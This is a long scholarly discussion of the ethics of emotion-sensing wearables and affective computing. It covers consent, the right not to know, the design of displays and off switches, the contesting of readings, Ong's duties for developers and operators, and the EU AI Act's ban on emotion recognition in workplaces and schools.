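The result is less certain than it looks. The published statistics are consistent with an analysis that treated all 256 ratings as if each came from a different person, although each participant gave four. One person's ratings tend to be alike, so they provide less evidence than 256 independent ratings would. The researchers also recruited through departmental mailing lists and community websites, and more than half of the participants had postgraduate education.

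It is also unclear whether the contract made the sensing more acceptable or only made it feel that way. The contract group read about a better system, one that kept data anonymous, used it for a single purpose and had kept its promises for a month. If the promises were true, people were right to feel less intruded on. But no group read a contract that gave the website sweeping rights. If such a contract had also reassured people, the effect would have come from the formality of a contract and not its terms. Reynolds and Picard describe people's sense of violation as a bias that a contract may relieve. That seems wrong, because someone who minds a camera reading her sadness to sell her music may be judging it correctly.

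A contract makes sensing more acceptable when it limits what the operator may do, when the person could have refused, and when someone can hold the operator to it. Otherwise the contract may do harm by calming people who have good reason to object. In a later thesis, *Adversarial Uses of Affective Computing and Ethical Implications*, Reynolds found that people's ethical judgments also depended heavily on the context. The experiments used working systems that sent people's emotional signals to an adversary. One was a job interview in which interviewers earned rewards for hiring honest candidates, and another was a poker-like game.

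### Choosing not to know

Some people would rather not see their stress score. Canali, De Marchi and Aliverti (2023), in *Wearable Technologies and Stress*, note that knowing more about one's stress can increase it, and that many devices lack medical certification and give only approximate scores. Medical ethicists have long debated a similar wish not to know, mostly about genetic test results.

Davies and Savulescu (2021), in *The Right Not to Know*, treat this right as a claim against particular people, such as one's doctor, not against everyone. If Jane's father tells her that he has Huntington's disease, she learns that she has a 50% chance of developing it, but he hasn't violated the right she holds against her doctor. Similarly, a friend can tell Ana that she looks tense without violating her right, but a company that infers her emotions from sensors would violate it by showing her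 "Stressed" after she has asked it not to.

Davies and Savulescu reject the criticism that people who refuse relevant information can't govern their own lives. They distinguish the decision about whether to receive information from the later decisions that would use it. A woman who knows what Huntington's involves, and that she has a 50% chance of developing it, can make a well-informed choice not to take the test. Her later choices about children or savings will be less informed, but nobody has a duty to be as autonomous as possible.

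The critics have an even weaker case against Ana. Savulescu himself wrote with Robertson in 2001 that choosing how one's life should go "requires holding true beliefs". If most of a band's alerts are wrong, Ana may understand her life better without them.

For designers, the most useful point is that asking people whether they want information can reveal it. Davies and Savulescu imagine someone asking a traveller whether he wants to know if the bridge ahead is safe. The traveller can infer that it isn't. Similarly, if a band offers to reveal the wearer's emotional state only when it has detected stress, the offer reveals the stress. Doctors avoid this problem in pregnancy by offering the same screening to everyone, and a band could ask during setup, before it has measured anything. Hiding only some readings can also reveal them. If Ana hid "stressed" readings but kept "calm" ones, a blank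 screen would mean "stressed".

In *The right not to know*, Andorno (2004) argues that a person has to claim this right by an explicit choice. That makes sense in medicine, where doctors normally have a duty to inform their patients. A company has no duty to announce a weak guess about someone's mood. A customer who buys a stress band has already chosen to see the scores, but Ana's employer gave her one, so hers should stay blank until she asks to see them.

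Shen and colleagues report that research participants, when asked, overwhelmingly want their own results, but advise more caution with machine-generated results that no person has checked.

Dive (2021), in *From a Right to a Preference*, objects that not wanting to know is only a preference, which others should weigh against everything else that matters. The disagreement matters in practice when the information would do a lot of good. Berkman, in *Is There a Right Not to Know*, locates the problem in these cases, where respecting patients' choices can conflict with helping them. A lorry driver who is falling asleep can't reasonably demand that the alarm stay silent. But almost nothing weighs against Ana's wish not to see a stress score, so her wish should decide the matter whether we call it a right or a preference.

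If an employee chooses not to see her emotion readings but her manager can still see them, she can't dispute them. Outside emergencies, the operator should therefore not share the readings of anyone who has declined to see them.

### Work, family, strangers and illness

Suppose Ana's employer calls its wristband scheme voluntary and offers £30 a month to anyone who joins. The main problem is that her manager sets her pay and can see who joined. The money is less of a concern, since people accept payment for medical trials. Her consent could be valid if an outside provider ran the scheme, only she saw her readings, and the employer couldn't find out whether she took part.

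Employers may offer to look only at team averages, but these protect people poorly in small teams. If four colleagues average 40 and the average rises to 48.4 when Ana joins, her score is 82, assuming the others' scores haven't changed. Agreeing to group reports in a team of five comes close to agreeing to individual ones, and employers should explain this on the consent form.

Parents have to decide for young children, but they do so on the child's behalf, so they can consent to a seizure alarm but not to a school ranking pupils by mood. *Wearables and behavioral coding show promise*, a 2026 study of predicting severe outbursts in children, warns that wearables used outside therapy sessions could stigmatise the children or reduce their autonomy and trust. Antle and Kitson (2021) argue that designers of children's body sensors should consider such questions during early research, because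 prototypes shape later commercial products. A boy of 13 can refuse for himself, and his parents would need a serious reason to override him. Wanting to know whether he is unhappy at school isn't a serious enough reason, since they can ask him. The records will also outlast his childhood, so he should be able to delete them when he grows up.

Partners may both want to share their emotion readings, and neither has formal power over the other. But someone who agreed in June may not want her partner to see "irritated" in the middle of a quarrel in October. If she turns off sharing that evening, he will probably guess why. Couples can reduce the problem by agreeing that either may pause at any time without explaining, and by pausing now and then for no reason. If one partner would punish the other for pausing, the agreement isn't voluntary.

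Bystanders usually aren't given a consent form. A visitor who sits in an office chair that measures heart rate and breathing may never learn that it does. Reynolds and Picard were already worried in 2004 about a US defence research programme that emphasised detecting emotion without people's knowledge or consent. If an operator can't practically ask every visitor, that is a reason not to infer their feelings. A sign on the door doesn't help much if the visitor's only alternative is to miss the meeting. The device's owner can't consent for the others in the room.

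Illness can impair the judgment that consent depends on. Shen and colleagues point out that a manic episode or severe psychosis can reduce both a patient's capacity to decide and their awareness of their own state. The stakes are also higher for these patients, because worrying data could lead to a police visit or involuntary hospitalisation. *Using a Transdisciplinary Approach in Learning Communities for Designing Wearable Stress Management* (2026) describes a Dutch project on stress wearables in which carers and legal representatives gave consent for residents with dementia. A carer who knew the resident well helped them put on the device and watched how they reacted. The researchers planned to treat any distress or resistance as withdrawal of consent, but saw none.

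That rule suits someone whose capacity is declining, but a person with bipolar disorder may be able to plan ahead. Suppose Daniel, while well, agrees that his clinic may phone his sister if his sleep and activity start to resemble the weeks before his last manic episode. When the pattern returns, he says he has never felt better and wants the monitoring to stop. His earlier decision was probably better informed, and it justifies the phone call he agreed to. It doesn't justify telling his employer or detaining him, which he never agreed to, or forcing him to wear the sensor band. If he takes it off, the clinic can still phone him and ask how he is.

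## How a reading is shown, disputed and switched off

Ana agrees once to wear the wristband, but it produces readings all day, and its design determines what she can do about them. The same pulse and sweat data could appear as "Stressed, 82" on her manager's dashboard or as a question on her own screen. She needs a way to dispute false readings and to stop the readings when she no longer wants them. To do either, she has to know that the software is inferring her emotions.

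### Knowing that, what and how

Transparency about an emotion-sensing system covers three things: that the system infers feelings, what it inferred about a particular person, and how it reached that conclusion from their biodata. People often know only some of these. Someone who wears a Garmin watch knows that it scores stress and can see the score, but can't find out how Garmin calculated it. A visitor who sits in an office chair that measures heart rate may know none of the three.

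A system can also collect detailed information about a person who can't see how it works. After a month, the company that runs Ana's band has a record of her pulse for every meeting and a guess about how she felt in each one, while she has only a list of numbers. Adding a sensor would give the company more information about Ana without showing her anything more about the company.

Grill and Andalibi (2022), in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, interviewed 13 US adults in 2019 about what they would want to know if a social media platform detected their emotions. Each person recalled an emotional experience and imagined that the platform they used most had detected how they felt about it. They considered three scenarios, in which they had posted openly about the feeling, only hinted at it, or posted nothing about it. The answers therefore concern posts,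 pictures and browsing, and apply to wristbands only by analogy.

All 13 participants thought that companies explain too little. They wanted to be told that detection was happening, which data it used and what it concluded about them. Many also wanted to know its purpose, which none of the three kinds of transparency covers. One asked why a company would want to know whether she was happy. Another thought companies could keep secret how an algorithm works as long as they published its purpose and output.

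That is probably right for most users, since Ana would gain little from reading the model's code. But keeping the workings secret would also stop other people from checking the system for her. Another participant, who said she knew nothing about technology, still wanted the explanation because she could find someone who understood it. She also wanted proof, warning that "just because they tell you something doesn't necessarily mean it's the truth".

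Some participants assumed the technology must be accurate because companies have so much data. Several thought accuracy would be worse than error, and one said, "If it's not accurate, I'm probably more okay with it." Another said a trusted prediction could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, particularly for young people still learning to understand their feelings. The same participant added that people can dismiss a system they know is inaccurate, but may believe one they know nothing about because clever people built it. So Ana most needs to know how often the band is wrong and what else can raise the score.

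A sample of thirteen people, mostly young, female and well educated, can't show how common these views are. Social media users can also choose what to post, but Ana can't choose her skin conductance in the same way. Some participants doubted that software could find their real feelings behind posts they had composed for an audience.

Most participants wanted transparency so they could act on their own, by posting less, deleting their content or leaving the platform. Grill and Andalibi point out that a large company can ignore individual protests, and that leaving is hard for people who depend on a platform for support. Leaving would be harder for Ana, because she might have to give up her job. So telling her what the system does is of limited use unless she can also change what it does.

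### Raw signal, arousal or a named feeling

A designer has to decide how much interpretation to display. At one extreme, a device can present only the signal, with no label that could misstate the person's feelings. In Howell (2020), *Emotional Meaning Making with Data*, pairs of strangers sat on a bench that played the live, unfiltered sound of their hearts. Many listened in silence, and themes in their comments afterwards included calm, intimacy and the vulnerability of life.

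Raw signals are harder to use when someone wants an answer. Sanches, Höök and colleagues recount in *Ambiguity as a Resource to Inform Proto-Practices* (2017) that when heart-rate monitors for athletes first went on sale, their users didn't know how to interpret the numbers. Athletes and trainers had to experiment, and eventually shared tables of target heart rates by age. A runner can check such a table against race times. Ana has nothing equivalent for skin conductance, so a raw trace might leave her guessing, and a manager who saw it would guess too.

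At the other extreme, some displays label a feeling. Howell, Chuang and colleagues (2018), in *Emotional Biosensing*, examined several products then on sale. A wristband called Feel sorted people's states into categories such as "joyful" and "distressed" and offered exercises to boost their mood. Moodmetric, a ring, rated mood from 0 to 100. Spire, a clip that tracked breathing, could suggest a quick breathing exercise, and the researchers asked how that would come across during a family emergency. They recommended more humility about what such devices can reveal.

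Makers have since become more careful in places, though not consistently:

| Product | What it presents | Who names the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Feel (2018) | A category such as "sad" or "content" | The software |
| Moodmetric (2018) | A number from 0 to 100 | Nobody, though the name suggests mood |
| Garmin's stress score | A number from 0 to 100, with 76 or more called high stress | The software |
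| Oura's daytime stress feature | Bands including "stressed", "engaged" and "relaxed" | The software |
| Fitbit's Body Response | An alert, then a prompt to record a mood | The wearer |
| Apple's State of Mind | A scale from very unpleasant to very pleasant, which the user fills in | The wearer |

Oura says on its help page that its ring can't detect psychological stress, yet most people would take the labels "stressed" and "engaged" as descriptions of how they feel. Google's approach is closer to what the evidence supports, because its device asks wearers how they feel when their skin conductance rises and lets them name the feeling. State of Mind, which Apple added to its phones and watches in 2023, is a diary and infers nothing from the body.

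The products also differ in what a wearer can change. State of Mind users write every entry themselves, so they can delete one and replace it. Oura users can tag a day with, for example, coffee or alcohol, but a tag only puts an explanation beside the score. A wearer who thinks a calculated score is wrong usually can't replace it, because the maker treats it as a measurement.

A display can show arousal, as in "your body is more activated than usual", which falls between the raw signal and a named feeling. Sanches and colleagues studied a looser version of this with Affective Health, a system that combined a skin-conductance sensor with a phone app that showed arousal in deliberately ambiguous images. It grew out of a digital diary the group built in 2005, which set body data beside records such as text messages. Twenty-three people used Affective Health for a month, much longer than the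 two days people spent with the colour-changing shirt, and gave weekly interviews.

The researchers aimed for what they call evocative balance, where an image leaves the user something to interpret but isn't too abstract to connect with what they felt. They introduced the system to everyone in the same way, but some people used it to manage stress and others to improve at sport, track emotions, log daily life, change their behaviour, or learn what sort of person they were. Some of these interpretations contradicted each other.

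The ambiguous display let wearers decide what their data meant, as the designers hoped. But most wearers soon settled on one idea of what the system was for, sometimes so firmly that they didn't notice data that conflicted with it. A vague display can let people interpret their own data without leading them to question their interpretations. Sanches and colleagues concluded that designers should keep the display open to interpretation but offer more guidance, and build specialised versions once they know what people want the data for.

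Context is one form of guidance. The researchers describe a system by Rafal Kocielnik and colleagues that displayed slow changes in skin conductance as colours beside the meetings and tasks in the wearer's calendar. Users could connect the colours with their day and sometimes found patterns that surprised them. If Ana's own phone combined her skin conductance readings with her calendar, she could see that her arousal rises before meetings where she has something to say.

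Who sees an ambiguous display matters more than how ambiguous it is, because ambiguity protects the person being sensed only when she is the one interpreting it. If only Ana sees a patch of red at 10.15, she can decide whether it means nerves, keenness or having climbed the stairs. If the patch appears on her manager's dashboard, he decides, and he may choose whichever meaning fits what he already thinks of her.

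### Showing doubt and staying silent

A designer who keeps the word "stressed" can be honest about its uncertainty by having the system abstain, or give no reading, when the evidence is too weak. Showing the model's confidence as a percentage doesn't do this, because people tend to take it as the chance that they are stressed.

When a band abstains from uncertain readings, its alerts are right more often, but it misses more. In an ordinary week, Ana is stressed on 100 occasions, and her imagined band gives 220 alerts, of which 85 are right. Suppose its makers raise the threshold so that it gives only 40 alerts, of which 30 are right. The share that are right rises from 39 to 75 per cent, but the band now misses 70 of the 100 stressful moments instead of 15. This is a good trade for a stress score, because Ana loses little when the band misses one, but it would be a terrible trade for a seizure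 alarm.

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*, measured this trade-off on recorded and written conversations, not body signals. Their software tried to predict when a speaker's emotion was about to change, and could either commit to a prediction or wait. They used conformal risk control, in which the developer chooses an acceptable average error, then uses conversations with known answers to set a threshold strict enough to stay within it. If new conversations resemble the old ones, the average error of the predictions the software commits to should also stay within the limit.

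It did so in all 12 of the main tests. On the hardest set of conversations, however, the software made far fewer predictions and caught far fewer of the real changes. The researchers also found that one language model's stated confidence didn't help separate its good predictions from its bad ones, while another's did. Developers therefore can't assume that a system's confidence figure reliably shows when it should withhold a prediction.

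The guarantee also applies to an average, so a band's errors across 1,000 employees could stay within the limit and still be concentrated on Ana, whose keenness looks like stress every time. Someone whose body differs from those in the training data might get frequent errors or, with a better system, mostly blanks. Blanks are preferable, but an employer might think the person isn't wearing the band. A dashboard that shows who has blanks would put pressure on the people for whom the device works worst.

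### Asking before telling

A system that is unsure of a person's emotion can ask them, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest, indirectly, how much the answer could help. Their best predictions of a speaker's next emotional state in a conversation started from that speaker's previous state. Simply repeating the previous state scored 0.625 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the best model trained to predict the next state directly from words and sound scored 0.14. The 0.625 relied on human ratings of the previous state, and the score fell to 0.07 when software had to estimate that state too. This evidence is indirect because the ratings came from observers, not the speakers.

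People who have seen a label for their emotions tend to adopt it, so it is safer to ask how they feel before showing them a reading. In *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues (2024) used a web form that asked people to photograph their face and surroundings and to write what was happening and how they felt. The form then showed how MorphCast, a commercial face-reading system, had classified their emotions, and asked them to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5. Participants used the form in daily life for about a week and then gave interviews.

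Because people had already recorded their own answer, they could criticise the software instead of wondering about themselves. They identified conditions that seemed to make it less accurate and ways it repeatedly misclassified them. Howell and colleagues also warn designers about labels that stigmatise people. The form analysed faces, but a wristband could also ask for the wearer's own answer before showing its reading, without any new technology.

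A question can still reveal the reading if it appears only when Ana's skin conductance jumps. The makers could avoid this by also asking at random times, so that a prompt doesn't indicate a jump. They could then learn from comparing her answers at moments the software flagged with her answers at other times.

Asking people at random times how they feel interrupts them more often, and they get tired of it. People with alexithymia find the question hard to answer, so they may gain little from a band that keeps asking it. They could choose in advance to receive suggestions worded as possibilities, such as "some people describe this as tense or excited", and reject both words if neither fits.

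### Who sees it first, and what "off" stops

These choices combine in different ways. Here is Ana's meeting under five designs, all using the same sensor:

| Design | What Ana sees | What her manager sees |
|---|---|---|
| Shared verdict | "Stressed, 82" | "Stressed, 82" |
| Private description | "Your body is more activated than usual" | Nothing |
| Question first | "How are you feeling?", then the reading if she wants it | Nothing, unless she sends it |
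| Abstention | No reading, because the evidence is weak | Nothing |
| Measurement only | Her pulse | Nothing |

When the band shares its verdict with Ana's manager, he has a view of how she feels before she speaks, so she has to start by explaining herself. If she sees the reading before he does, she can correct it first. But if the system sends readings automatically unless she blocks them, each blocked reading leaves a gap in the record, and he could draw conclusions from the gap. It is better for the band to send a reading only when she chooses to.

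Consent to measurement doesn't cover inferring emotions, so the wearer needs a switch that turns off emotion readings while the sensor keeps running. The switch could hide the reading from her, stop the software from calculating it, or stop the company from keeping the body data from which it could calculate the reading later. If the switch only hides the reading, the company still stores it, and she can't dispute it because she can't see it.

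A setting that does nothing would probably still make its user feel better. In 2018, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues studied settings that were supposed to control what appeared in a social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, even if the settings behaved at random, and the researchers concluded that the controls acted as placebos. When the feed didn't match what people had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

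A placebo control, one that does nothing, is more dangerous on an emotion sensor than on a news feed. People can see what is in their feed, but a wearer can't see whether a server is still calculating her stress. A company's off switch could have no effect, by design or because of a fault, and still reduce complaints. Wearers' satisfaction with the controls is therefore poor evidence that the controls protect them.

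Tangible proof, which one participant told Grill and Andalibi she wanted, is the right remedy. The strongest proof is a band that does its calculations on the wrist and sends nothing to the company. An outside engineer can check this by monitoring what the band transmits. If the data goes to a server, the company could give each wearer a log of every inference about them and everyone who viewed each one, and let an independent inspector compare the log with the server. After Ana turned inference off, the log should show no new entries.

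### When Ana says "that is wrong"

In *Who gets to say how you feel?*, Kim traces the idea of affective sovereignty to a job candidate whose automated video interview gave her a low score for enthusiasm. According to Kim, the candidate had been nervous, and in her culture restraint is a sign of respect. The score was already in her file, and she had no way to contest it. Her score came from video, but one from a wristband could end up in a file in the same way.

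Contestability is the degree to which a person can dispute a system's output and have the dispute change something. In 2022, Kars Alfrink and colleagues reviewed research on contestable AI and described such AI as responsive to human intervention from design through use. They list features such as explanations, controls that let people change a decision, ways to request human review, and tools for outside scrutiny.

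Correcting a disputed emotion reading could mean changing the record, the model or what other people believe. Suppose Ana marks "Stressed, 82" as wrong and writes "keen". The company could correct her file but not the model, and the band would make the same mistake at the next meeting. It could retrain the model but leave "stressed" in her file. Or it could correct both and never tell the manager, who has already seen the reading and given the next presentation to someone else.

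When Ana disputes a reading, the company should remove the label from her record. If it only adds a note, so that the file reads "Stressed, 82 (employee disagrees)", the accusation stays and Ana looks argumentative. If the company wants to count its errors, it can keep the disputed reading and the correction without her name.

Correcting what others believe takes more preparation, because the company can only notify people if it recorded who saw the reading. Someone who glanced at a colleague's screen won't be in the log. Even a notified manager may still half-believe the original, so it helps to word the correction as plainly as the reading: "The stress reading for Ana at 10.15 was wrong." A manager who acted on the reading should also reconsider what he did.

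Kim (2026), in *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap*, proposes evaluating contestability as part of a system's performance, alongside accuracy. Evaluators would check whether a person can reject or revise an inference, whether the correction changes what the system does later, and whether the person can restrict or delete emotional records, or have them expire. These are good tests because a control that does nothing would fail them. A tester could press a button marked "wrong" a hundred times and count how often the same mistake came back. The tests don't cover other people who saw the reading, such as a manager, so an evaluator should also check whether those people learned that it was withdrawn.

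### Putting a price on overriding people

Kim's earlier framework tries to build the same protections into the system's calculations. An ordinary model learns to minimise one thing, its prediction error. Kim's has three costs to minimise:

total risk = prediction error + cost of overriding the user + penalty for manipulating the user

One penalty discourages the system from contradicting the person's self-report, and another discourages it from using coercion or deception to influence what they feel. When the system is uncertain, or when its next step would go against the person's stated preferences, the best policy is to abstain and ask.

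A simplified calculation shows when the band should abstain from showing a label and ask Ana instead. Let q be the chance that she would reject the label, C the harm of contradicting her, and A the harm of interrupting her with a question. Displaying the label does q × C harm on average, and asking does A, so the band should ask whenever q is greater than A ÷ C. If contradicting her is four times as bad as interrupting her, it should ask whenever q is above one in four. In her ordinary week, 61 per cent of the alerts are wrong, so it should nearly always ask.

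The result depends on who sets C. An employer that regards Ana's objections as a nuisance could set it so low that the band almost never asks her about a reading, and still comply with the formula. Because the formula treats an override as a loss, a large enough gain elsewhere can also outweigh it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that she has the *final* say. Kim partly addresses this with rules that don't depend on the formula. A machine-readable policy, which Kim calls the Affective Sovereignty Contract, can disable inference completely in certain settings, limit the number of interruptions and specify which emotions the system may ask about. While the system runs, a series of checks for uncertainty, policy and coercion can pass a decision to the user, who may confirm, correct or decline the reading.

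When the article appeared, Kim had tested the framework only in simulation, with a study of 48 people planned. With the protections on, the share of cases in which the system contradicted the simulated user's self-report fell from 32.4 to 14.1 per cent, averaged over ten runs. The rate at which it repeated a mistake after correction fell from 36.4 to 13.2 per cent. But the system deferred to the user on about 70 per cent of decisions. Kim considers this the purpose of the design and calls it respect.

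The drop in overrides is weak evidence of learning, because a system that asked the user every time would have no overrides without having learned anything. If the 14.1 per cent is a share of all decisions, the system contradicted the user in nearly half of the 30 per cent it made itself, a worse rate than before. If it is a share only of the decisions the system made, the system contradicted the user in about four of every 100 decisions overall, a large improvement. The fall in repeated mistakes is more persuasive because it measures whether corrections had any effect.

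Simulated users also never tire of answering. If Ana's band checked every half hour of an eight-hour day and deferred to her 70 per cent of the time, she would get about 11 questions a day. The Dutch students who wore Garmin bands answered at most four a day. After a week, Ana might tap any answer just to dismiss the question.

Inoshita criticises the framework for taking the chance that a user will reject a label as given, without separating uncertainty that more data could remove from ambiguity that would remain. A system that can't distinguish the two can't predict whether asking the user now will let it ask less later. In *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap*, Kim welcomes the distinction but refuses to base the person's authority on it. Kim says that even a very reliable system's record can justify only relying on it, a warning or limited action, not giving it authority over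 what someone's emotions mean.

### What it costs to correct a feeling

Most designs leave the work of correcting readings to the person sensed. Ana has to check all 220 of her alerts to find the 135 false ones. At 20 seconds each, that is more than an hour of unpaid work on top of her job. People who are busy, unwell or frequently misread will fall behind, so their records will be the least accurate. If the company counts uncorrected readings as accepted, it will conclude that the band works well.

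An employer can spare employees from having to dispute false readings by letting readings expire unless the employee confirms them, for example within a day. The employer would keep far fewer readings, but it would lose only unconfirmed ones.

Ana also reveals information about herself each time she corrects a reading. "Stressed, 82" is only a weak guess, but if she replies "not stressed, keen, because I want the Leeds account", she gives a reliable account of her ambitions. Her corrections are also the labelled examples the company needs to improve the band's readings of her. The pregnant healthcare worker similarly lost her privacy by explaining a reading. Ana should therefore be able to reject a reading with one tap, without giving a reason, and decide separately whether the model may learn from her answer.

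Disputes can also affect how a manager sees the wearer. If Ana disputes all 135 false alerts, she will be right every time, but a manager who sees the total may conclude that she is in denial. If she disputes only the worst ones, he may take the others as true. People are more likely to challenge a "stressed" reading than a mistaken "calm" one, so a suspicious reader has some reason to discount the corrections. The manager can't draw any of these conclusions if he can't see who disputes what.

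The hardest part of disputing a reading is finding evidence. An employee whom the door log wrongly records as late can produce a train ticket or a colleague who saw her arrive. The only evidence of Ana's keenness at 10.15 is her memory of it and the band's own recording, which fits both her account and the reading she disputes. Alfrink and colleagues rightly recommend human review of automated decisions in general, but here the reviewer would have to choose between Ana's word and the number, and a reviewer who works for the company might find the number easier to defend.

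An appeal modelled on factual disputes therefore doesn't suit feelings. If Ana has the final say, her correction should take effect immediately, without anyone's approval. An employer could object that workers would also delete accurate readings. They would, and the record would then contain only what they are willing to say, which the employer could have learned by asking them. The objection is stronger for states that leave evidence. A driver who disputes a drowsiness alert can ask someone to check the video, and the alert should stand if his eyes were closed.

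Individual corrections also can't reveal a pattern. Ana knows that the band misreads her, but not whether it misreads everyone who is keen or everyone on the same heart medicine. Grill and Andalibi noticed that none of their 13 participants thought of organising with others, and recommended collective ways of holding companies to account, including audits of whole systems. Howell and colleagues show that people without technical training can help, as their participants found repeated errors by comparing labels with their own answers for a week.

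Suppose 200 employees used Ana's band and each sent their rejected readings, without names, to a union or an outside auditor. If workers over 50 rejected twice as many alerts as the rest, the auditor could report it without anyone having to prove what they felt. The employer shouldn't hold these readings, because it would have a reason to explain the disputes away. The auditor would have to repeat the audit after each software update, since a new version may make different mistakes. An audit can only establish how well the band does what its maker claims, and Howell and colleagues note that this leaves open whether anyone should use it for that purpose.

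## Whether to ban emotion inference or permit it with safeguards

Switches, corrections and audits limit the damage a wristband can do, but Ana's employer can still choose to introduce one. Legislators could prevent this by banning emotion inference, either everywhere or in places such as offices and schools. They could instead permit it on conditions, such as independent proof that a product works. The European Union has banned some uses and set conditions on others, while US states have mostly regulated particular kinds of data.

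### Weak science and unequal power

Some supporters of a ban cite evidence that emotion inference is inaccurate. *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (Ong, 2021) describes how doubts about the science led researchers at the AI Now Institute to call for a ban on emotion recognition in "decisions that impact people's lives and access to opportunities". If a reading is a poor guide to what someone feels, a decision based on it is close to arbitrary, which is a strong reason to keep today's stress scores out of hiring and promotion. But the argument would no longer hold if sensors became accurate, and it gives little reason to stop a runner from looking at a doubtful score on her own watch.

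Other supporters of a ban point to unequal power. Workers and pupils can't easily refuse monitoring, and whoever holds the readings can use them against the person measured. Like Prégent's case for restraint, this argument gets stronger as readings get more accurate. It also applies beyond the office, because a border guard or a police officer has more power over people than Ana's manager has over her. It doesn't count against a band that Ana buys for herself and that shares its readings with no one else.

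The argument that the science is weak supports a test that a good enough product could pass, while the argument about unequal power supports banning emotion inference in certain settings, however good the product is. EU legislators gave both reasons, but their ban depends on the setting and sets no accuracy threshold.

A ban is also easier to enforce, because an inspector checking for emotion inference at work only has to find the system. If the rule instead prohibited unfair use of the readings, the inspector would have to find out why a manager made a particular decision, such as assigning a presentation to a different employee.

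### Ong's duties for developers and operators

Ong, who studies affective computing, argues for permission on conditions, and wants to divide the responsibility. The developer, who designs and trains a system, owes "provable beneficence", meaning that the developer must show that the system benefits the person sensed more than it costs them. The operator owes "responsible stewardship" of the data and of the decisions that follow. Without this division, Ong expects each to blame the other when something goes wrong. Each has four duties:

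| Duty | Who holds it | What it would mean for Ana's band |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific validity | Developer | Show independent reviewers that "stressed" matches what wearers feel |
| Less bias | Developer | Test the band on people with dark skin or heart disease |
| Generalisability | Developer | Show that a model trained on laboratory stress works in an office |
| Transparency and accountability | Developer | Publish who supplied the training data, and advertise the limits |
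| A purpose fixed in advance | Operator | Name one use and keep to it |
| Checking outcomes | Operator | Find out whether employees are better off |
| Privacy, consent and data ownership | Operator | Let Ana refuse, and delete her data if she asks |
| Quality assurance | Operator | Train whoever reads the dashboard, and secure the data |

Responsibility needs to be divided carefully between developer and operator because a system may not work on people unlike those it was trained on. An operator may want to use a system on elderly people when the developer trained it on younger adults. The operator can't retrain the model, and the developer has no incentive to pay for new tests. Ong holds the operator responsible for the use, so the operator must demand proof before signing the contract and supply data for the tests, and the developer must help. Under this rule, an employer whose staff include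 people on heart medicine would have to ask the band's maker for evidence about such people. A maker that had excluded them from its studies would have no such evidence.

Ong illustrates the need for a fixed purpose with a bank that records customers' emotions to improve its service and later uses the same data to predict who will repay a loan. The customers never agreed to the second use, and nobody has shown that it works.

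Applied strictly, these duties would rule out Ana's dashboard even without a ban. The benefit has to go to the person sensed, so the company's gain doesn't count, and the band fails the test of validity anyway. But for software that assesses job applicants, Ong leaves open how to weigh the applicant's risk against the employer's benefit. Ong recommends that regulators pay special attention where people can't opt out, and lists much the same settings as supporters of a ban do: hiring, the monitoring of employees and students, and public surveillance.

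The remaining disagreement is largely about who should check these systems. Ong would have developers appoint outside scientists to review their products, and operators appoint staff to represent the people being monitored. Both the reviewers and the staff would depend on the companies they were meant to restrain. Ong accepts that ethical guidelines have no legal force and suggests public audits, like those a US standards agency runs for face recognition. Those audits work because people agree on whose face is in a photograph, but there is no similar agreement on the correct stress score.

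### Support that a ban would stop

Opponents of a ban reply that it would also stop people from getting help. A workplace ban, for example, would rule out the burnout alerts that one participant in Corvite's survey wanted.

Many who make this reply have a commercial interest in the technology. The European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cite a magazine article in which backers of brain sensing at work promised happier and more productive staff. The article covered InnerEye and Emotiv, which sell the technology. As evidence of medical benefits, the Commission cites a 2007 paper on autism by Rana el Kaliouby, Rosalind Picard and Simon Baron-Cohen. In 2009, el Kaliouby and Picard founded Affectiva, which sold emotion-recognition software. A commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from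 people who don't have one.

The reply is strongest for people who can't get help any other way, such as someone having a seizure, and a ban with a medical exception can leave that help in place. It is much weaker in an office, where an employer can detect overwork by checking people's hours or asking them, and an employee who wants a stress score can wear a private band.

A ban like the EU's would still stop some people from getting help they want. Suppose an autistic employee wants a trusted colleague to be warned when his physiological arousal rises, and the only suitable sensor band isn't a certified medical device. Under the EU's rules, as the Commission reads them, his employer couldn't lawfully run the scheme. A narrower ban could allow it if the employee asked for it, could end it at any time, and his managers couldn't see the readings.

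### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as AI meant to detect or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and the data doesn't have to identify anyone. The European Commission counts heartbeats and brain recordings as biometric data, and skin conductance is also clearly physiological. Written text is not biometric data under this definition.

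The Act's preamble gives examples of emotions, including sadness, excitement and satisfaction, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Stress is on neither list, but the Commission considers workplace stress scores banned when employers use them to judge anxiety.

The ban stops anyone from selling or using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads "workplace" broadly, to include job applicants, contractors, volunteers and people who work online. It reads the exceptions narrowly:

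- Medical use means therapeutic use of certified medical devices. Detecting burnout or depression among staff doesn't qualify, and neither does general monitoring of stress or wellbeing.
- Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may monitor stress where it creates a specific danger, such as around hazardous machinery or chemicals, but may not reuse the data to assess performance.
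- In either case, the employer has to consider whether something less intrusive would work.

These rules would ban some products already on sale, but not others, if employers used them in the EU. MorphCast's labels for people in video meetings would be unlawful, since the Commission gives that use as an example of a prohibited one. So would an office chair that estimated employees' nervousness. The ban wouldn't cover Aware's scoring of Slack messages, because it analyses text, or cameras that look for tired lorry drivers, because fatigue isn't an emotion. A call centre could analyse its customers' voices for anger but not its agents'.

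Outside work and education, emotion recognition is lawful but "high-risk". Developers will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and document accuracy, including for particular groups. Operators must also tell people that a system is analysing their emotions.

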